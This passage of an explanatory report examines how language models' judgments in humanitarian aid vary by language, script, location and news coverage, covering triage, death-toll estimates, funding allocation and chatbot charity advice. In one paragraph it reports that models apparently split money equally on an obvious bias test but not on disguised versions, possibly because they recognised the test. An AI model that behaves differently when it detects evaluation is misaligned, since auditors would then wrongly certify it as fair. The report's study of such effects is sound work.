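The models missed about a third of emergencies even in English. Roman script mainly made them more likely to label a message too vague, which is the less dangerous mistake if the charity then asks a follow-up question. Most of the fall in the overall score came from messages that were not emergencies.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at the charity. Its programmes have reached 41 million people, and 56 per cent of its messages are in Roman script, so they assume about 23 million people write that way. They then apply an average performance penalty of 8.6 per cent, as if each of those people had sent one message. This is a rough projection, and most of the errors would not be missed emergencies.

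They also tried to find out whether the models had misunderstood the messages or had understood them but chosen the wrong label. They had GPT-5.1 read another model's reasoning about romanised messages that the other model had labelled wrongly. GPT-5.1 attributed 74 per cent of the errors in Telugu to misunderstanding the message, compared with 27 per cent in Hindi, which has more training text. From a separate set of translated medical questions, they kept only those that the model had understood in both scripts. On these, it scored 74.8 in native script, almost the same as its 74.7 in English, but only 70.9 in Roman script. Weak comprehension seems to explain most of the disadvantage of writing in another language, but not all of the disadvantage of using Roman script.

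Converting romanised messages back into native script closed most of the gap in overall scores, but it had to be done selectively. GPT-4o initially recognised 64.3 per cent of romanised emergencies. This fell to 51.7 per cent when it was told to convert every message and reason step by step before labelling it, but rose to 69.3 per cent when it did so only for messages it had first called too vague.

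Larger models also perform more consistently when only the instructions change language. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could identify human rights violations in Russian and Ukrainian social media posts and attacks on human rights defenders in English news. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still had F1 scores of about 0.8, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fell below 0.6 and reported violations in more than 80 per cent of the texts that contained none.

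Nemkova and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training rather than size. But the two unstable models were also very small, so the study can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size. It also didn't test posts written in Lingala or Burmese, which an agency in Congo or Myanmar would need to sort.

Bad translation and weak comprehension come from a shortage of all kinds of text in some languages, so they are not inherited news bias in the strict sense. Both would remain even if English-language newspapers covered every crisis in proportion to its severity. But they affect many of the people the press neglects.

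### Same symptoms, different advice

A model can also understand a message and still respond differently because of what the language suggests about the writer. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model rated the severity of the symptoms between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended an emergency room in 30 per cent of its answers in English and Arabic and never in Japanese or Hindi.

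The Japanese message translated back into English got about the same advice as the original, so poor translation was not the cause. The model apparently guessed the patient's country from the language. Saying that the patient was in the United States raised emergency-room recommendations by up to 76.7 percentage points for messages in other languages. Placing an English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut them from 30 to 6.7 per cent. Different advice may be reasonable in countries with different health systems, but a Hindi speaker in Texas would get advice based on the wrong country. An audit that compared only the severity scores would miss this problem.

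The language a model reasons in can also affect its judgement. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models as advisers to a fictional nuclear power that was already certain to win and had to decide whether to destroy a rival that couldn't retaliate. Given the same English description of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models in the wider study showed no language effect. A war game is very different from sorting calls for help, but the result shows that good comprehension doesn't guarantee the same judgement in every language.

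In other tests, the language of the prompt mattered less. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching language rarely changed a model's stance on disputes between countries. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, GPT-4o performed consistently across ten languages, though all ten are widely written and the cases used standard medical terms. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found a gap between languages in the overall score of every model except OpenAI's o3. The effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

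### Death tolls in the attacker's language

The best-known evidence that models repeat different accounts of the same event concerns GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked it how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language.

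GPT-3.5's death estimates were lower in Hebrew than in Arabic by 34 per cent of the average of the two, and lower in Turkish than in Kurdish by 33 per cent, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 points. For example, estimates of 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic would give a gap of 34 per cent. GPT-3.5 was also much more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or describe a different event, in the attacker's language. When Steinert and Kazenwadel counted those answers as zero deaths, the average gap rose above 50 per cent.

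GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test with ten strikes from each conflict. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models, so the result is better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how large it is now.

GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that the death tolls in Arabic reports matched an independent database of conflict deaths, so the Arabic press had not exaggerated them. The lower Hebrew estimates were closer to the record, so they don't suggest that the Hebrew press had played the deaths down. The error came from the model, which had probably confused obscure strikes with famous, deadlier ones, or with running totals for a whole conflict. News coverage may have contributed by determining which strikes were famous enough to cause the confusion.

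The Turkish answers are a clearer case of inherited news bias. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a death toll in the Turkish press for only one of the 50 strikes, and that report gave one death where the database recorded five. When asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurds, GPT-3.5 often described Kurdish militants' killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave. If Turkish outlets left out the Kurdish deaths, the model would have had little else in Turkish to draw on. The evidence is incomplete because the news archive contained no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, so coverage from the two sides of each conflict could not be compared. A similar problem could arise in Hausa or Amharic, where state-influenced broadcasters supply an unusually large share of the training text.

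Giving a model both sides' reports may not solve this. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tested 12 models on collections of news articles in two languages, with contradictory facts inserted, such as two different names for the singer of an invented band. When given about 25,000 words to read, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers. The prompt asked for "only the full name", which discouraged it from pointing out the conflict, but models still missed most contradictions in a smaller test without that instruction.

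Models tended to choose the version in the language of the question and often passed over the Russian one. Östling and Kurfalı did not test death tolls, but if the pattern holds there, someone who asks in Turkish about a strike on a Kurdish village will tend to get the figure from Turkish-language reports, without being told that Kurdish-language reports gave a different one.

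## How could skewed judgments change who gets help?

A skewed death toll or urgency rating does harm when somebody acts on it. Aid workers use language models widely, but mostly for reading and writing. In the systems that agencies describe, people or fixed rules choose between emergencies. A skewed model could still affect that choice through how it summarizes reports for officials and which reports it leaves out. Private donors have less protection because nobody checks a chatbot's advice before they follow it.

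### What aid agencies use now

Much of the interest in AI comes from a lack of money, and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". Humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary OECD figures that Nowak cites. The highest-priority plan of the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) covered only 87 million of the 239 million people in need in 2026. The UN is asking for $37 billion to reach 148 million of the 234 million people in need in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026).

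The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,729 aid workers. About 95 per cent had used AI for work, mainly commercial chatbots for writing, research, summaries and translation. Fewer than 10 per cent used it for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images, so the experiments on damage maps and conflict forecasts test uses that are still rare. Respondents volunteered, so the survey probably overstates how common AI is in the sector. But 54 per cent thought AI had led to better decisions, which suggests that it influences choices even where no official system exists. Only 23 per cent worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. The figure was 13 per cent in local organisations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily.

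Agencies have also built some systems themselves. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *HDX Signals* describes the OCHA service of the same name, which monitors data on about 200 places and sends an alert when a figure crosses a set threshold, for example when food prices rise steeply in a month. GPT-4o then summarises the related reports, and staff review every alert. The model therefore helps explain a crisis but doesn't choose which crises are flagged.

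Over about six months, these alerts informed more than $46 million in grants from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund to seven countries, including Namibia, which has no OCHA office. The fund already knew about the drought there, but the alert showed that 1.4 million people were likely to face acute hunger, up from 579,000 the year before.

ReliefWeb, OCHA's website for humanitarian reports, uses machine learning to label reports by country and type of disaster, and to flag duplicates. ACCORD, an Austrian Red Cross unit that compiles information about the countries asylum seekers come from, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft summaries. Its staff have caught and corrected invented details. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research* (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, 2026) concludes that AI mainly supports this kind of internal work, but the study left out aid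 distribution, so it can't show how common AI is there.

Other uses are trials or proposals. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reported that the International Rescue Committee was testing chatbots for displaced people in four countries. A team that serves the UK Foreign Office is testing language processing for early warning, according to Palladium's *From Data to Action*. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) proposes automating the kind of report that the World Health Organization's Africa office already drafts with Claude. None of these accounts describes a language model deciding which emergency gets funding.

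### Following one request

Suppose a nurse in a small town in eastern Chad writes to a charity that a well is contaminated and thirty children have severe diarrhoea. Suppose also that a system collects reports like hers, locates each one on a map, rates its urgency, ranks the reports and sends the top of the list to an official.

If the system collects only English documents and online news, it will miss her message, and no later step can recover it. OCHA's alerts use data instead of news articles, but as of early 2025 they covered farming conditions, conflict, displacement, hunger and food prices, so a disease outbreak alone would not have triggered one. ACCORD plans to have AI pick out the most relevant articles from large volumes of news. This would save its staff time, but the AI could select only from what the press had covered.

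If a message does reach the system, the system has to work out where it came from. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2025) tested this on English humanitarian documents. The best model, GPT-5, missed only 1 or 2 per cent of place names in rich and poor countries alike, while an older program missed 26 per cent in low-income countries and 7 per cent in high-income ones.

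Matching each name to a point on the map was harder. The researchers used 969 place names from 47 documents to compare a language model that could search a database of places with a fixed-rule program. The table shows how often each failed to get within 161 kilometres of the right place.

| Country's income level | Fixed rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 25% |
| Lower-middle | 44% | 21% |
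| Upper-middle | 42% | 23% |
| High | 65% | 7% |

The language model did better than the fixed rules at every income level, and its gap between the best and worst levels was about half as wide. But the improvement was smallest in the poorest countries. The fixed rules had worked worst in rich countries, so switching to a language model moved the disadvantage to poorer ones. The figures for rich countries may be unreliable, because humanitarian documents mention few places there. Fewer than 2 per cent of the place names in the full set of documents were in Europe.

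The model's overall scores imply that it put roughly 8 per cent of places in the wrong area and gave no location for another 10 per cent. An official who phones the charity will soon find out if the system has put the nurse's town in the wrong district, but nobody has a reason to phone if the town is missing from the map. Cafferata and colleagues similarly point out that place names a model fails to find may escape expert review altogether.

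Rating urgency is the step most exposed to skews from language and place names. A small model might misunderstand the nurse's French, and a larger one might treat an outbreak in Chad as normal. An official who opened her message could correct the rating, but a low rating could put the message too far down the list for the official to reach.

Small losses at each step compound. If collecting, locating and rating each keep 90 per cent of urgent reports from one region and 80 per cent from another, about 73 in 100 get through all three steps from the first region and about 51 from the second.

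### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The format of the decision can also change which group a model favours. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models rated each appeal from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. Lukk used names to vary the claimants' race and gender, but did not vary their region. All the appeals were in English and reflected life in the United States, so the results apply to aid between countries only by analogy.

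The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones when they rated appeals one at a time, but put Asian claimants behind white ones when they ranked appeals side by side. The differences were tiny, at most 0.09 of a point in the ratings and 0.07 of a place in the rankings. But an agency that tested a model's ratings and then used the model to rank requests could be wrong about which group the model favoured.

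When models divided money between people whose appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model always split it equally. Lukk then made the comparison less obvious by giving the claimants different stories, and rotated the names among the stories so that the effect of a name could still be measured. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, or about 5 per cent of an equal share among four people. The models may have recognised the simpler version as a test of bias, or they may have treated equal shares as the right answer when only the names differed. Either way, swapping the country's name in otherwise identical reports could make a model look fairer than it would be on ordinary messages.

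The cause of a person's need mattered far more than the name. Claimants in need because of something outside their control, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those whose own ordinary choices had caused it. People who blamed their drinking or something similarly stigmatised got another $691 less, unless they described efforts to change. Lukk's experiment didn't test how models judge countries, but if they do so in a similar way, they might give less to people in a famine that the press blames on a corrupt government than to equally hungry people in one it blames on drought.

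Even a small skew can matter when money is scarce. Suppose two regions each send 500 requests with the same range of needs. Each region's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the model scores one region's requests 3 points too low. If the agency can help 900 people, it will choose about 437 from the underrated region and 463 from the other. If it can help only 100, it will choose about 37 and 63. With the same scoring error, the underrated region's chance of help is 6 per cent lower than the other's in the first case and 41 per cent lower in the second.

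In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) argue more directly that public attention affects how models divide money. They asked Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok to each plan a social budget six times for Spain and six times for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 per cent, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in actual European budgets. They gave housing between 8 and 9 per cent, about four times its actual share. The researchers suggest that models' budgets reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pensions, rather than actual spending.

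The results don't establish that public debate influenced the models' allocations. The prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries, although they also mentioned ageing populations. The budget form had 72 lines, seven of them for housing, so an even split would have given housing 9.7 per cent without any influence from public debate. The actual shares also add up to roughly the whole budget even though they leave out education, justice and the environment, which the models had to fund as well. A model also isn't necessarily wrong to propose a budget that differs from the existing one. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how much public debate each area gets and check whether the models' allocations follow it.

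### What a human reviewer can catch

Nowak's AllotNet, a proposed system for allocating aid, follows the rule that software may build a queue for a person to review but "may not reject anyone on its own". AllotNet is a small statistical model, not a language model, and Nowak has so far trained it only on invented data. The rule would stop the software from formally rejecting the nurse. But if the money runs out halfway down the queue, everyone in the second half gets nothing, so the order still determines who gets help.

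Reviewers may also adopt the model's priorities. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their allocations shifted in the direction of the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An official who reads a model's summary before deciding is therefore a weaker safeguard against its bias than one who forms a view first.

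The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential assistance. Nowak points out that this requirement covers AI that a charity uses for its own cases only if the charity is acting for a public authority.

### Advice that nobody reviews

A donor who asks a chatbot where to give usually gets an answer that no specialist has checked. Any skew in the answer may be too small for her to notice, but it can add up across many donors. If a million people each gave 50 euros on a chatbot's advice, a skew that moved 4 per cent of the money would redirect two euros per person and two million euros in total. Because many people use the same few models, the errors in the advice they get might not cancel out.

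The little evidence on charity advice doesn't suggest that models simply follow the headlines. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a forum post from May, asked ten configurations of seven models where they would give money. Nine of the ten put global health first or second. Many answers drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. One commenter suggested that people in or near the movement write much of the online text that compares causes in general. If so, the models could be reflecting that part of their training text instead of the news.

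Another commenter asked Claude where to direct voluntary Muslim charity. Claude answered that Sudan probably topped the list, partly because it got a fraction of the media attention and donations that better-covered crises did. If Claude had inherited the news media's bias, we would expect it to rank Sudan low. But Sudan is a famous example of a neglected crisis, so Claude's training data may include many articles that describe it that way. Asking about a crisis too obscure to have that reputation would be a harder test.

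The answers also depended on the question. When another commenter told Gemini about taking a son to hospital and wanting to do more for other parents, the replies contained no ideas from effective altruism. When the donor with 200 euros asks about this month's emergencies, a chatbot that searches the web may answer largely from the news.

*Answer engine optimisation* (2026) describes an informal one-hour test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which scored their answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched evidence-based charity recommendations. Answers about the best charities in the world averaged 4.3, but answers to a question about the best non-profits in Africa averaged 2.2. The models mostly listed the largest organisations, and ChatGPT relied heavily on a single web page that no longer opened. The test is weak evidence of a regional skew because it included only one question about Africa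 and the scores were subjective. But it shows how a model with little good material can list the biggest charities instead of the best. A model might similarly treat the most reported crises as the most severe.

The user's location may affect the advice too. Many chatbots receive it in hidden text alongside the question. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models the names of 193 countries in this way, with requests unrelated to place. One model was told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, and it wrote about the tide there. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mentioned the user's country in up to 31.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.04 per cent without the location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.8 to 16.0 per cent, depending on where the location appeared.

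Col and Chan didn't test advice about charities or crises. A donor in Chile might well want to hear about Chilean charities, but if she asks for the world's worst emergencies, her location shouldn't change the list. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) found that naming a demographic group in instructions hidden from the user could change how models ranked claims on resources more than naming it in the user's own message. The study looked at groups of people, not countries, but a company that adds the user's country to hidden instructions could cause a similar shift without knowing it.

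### What organisations can change

An agency can reduce the risk from a language model's skewed judgments by ranking emergencies using severity data and using the model only to read and summarise. OCHA's alerts already work roughly this way. But where nobody collects good data, an alert may fail to trigger. For example, if half of a week's attacks were missing from the conflict records, the count might stay below the alert threshold. An agency should have an analyst review places with old or missing data instead of treating them as calm.

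Hiding place names makes sense when the location is irrelevant, such as when a model checks a photograph for collapsed roofs. It makes less sense for the nurse's message, because the distance to the nearest hospital affects how urgent the message is. The system could replace the town's name with facts such as that distance, rate the message, and then restore the name. A model might still guess the country from the language or the picture, and telling it to ignore such clues can make it miss real damage.

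Agencies could also report a system's accuracy separately for heavily and lightly covered places, giving both the detection rate and the number of false alarms for each group. This takes more data than a small pilot usually produces. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent, an agency would need about 290 real emergencies from each group.

Local staff can catch mistakes that an analyst in Geneva would miss, such as the system misreading a misspelt town or a polite phrase that locally means panic. They need to see some of the messages the system has ranked low, as well as those at the top. Suppose it marks 10,000 messages as not urgent and 200 of them are real emergencies. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of these, which is enough to reveal the problem but would leave the rest unfound. Drawing separate samples for each language or region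 would show where the system misses the most emergencies.

### Would people do any better?

People also allocate aid unevenly, so a flawed model could still be an improvement. US government relief, for example, fell when the Olympics crowded foreign disasters off television. A model that gave some weight to news coverage, but less than officials do, would make aid fairer.

An agency can't judge a model's error rate without knowing the error rate of whatever the model would replace. In Togo, a machine-learning system that used phone records to choose poor households for cash aid missed 53 per cent of the people it was meant to reach, according to figures Nowak cites. Choosing people by area would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. A formula based on household surveys would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a national registry that Togo didn't have. None of these methods used a language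 model, and choosing among households in one country is different from choosing among emergencies, but an agency would still need to make the same kind of comparison.

Neither Lukk nor Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had people do the same tasks as the models. A fair comparison of people and models would use emergencies that began after the model's training ended, so it couldn't recall how they turned out. Officials, the model, a severity formula, and officials using the model would each rank the emergencies from the same information. Researchers would then compare the rankings with the needs found in later surveys, and check whether emergencies with less news coverage ranked lower than others with similar needs.

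Studies comparing a model with officials would have to report the results for neglected emergencies separately. Suppose there are 20 severe emergencies, half of them well covered and half barely covered. Officials identify eight of the well-covered ones and four of the others, while the model identifies all ten well-covered ones and three of the others. The model identifies 13 in total and the officials 12, but replacing the officials with the model would leave one more neglected emergency without help.
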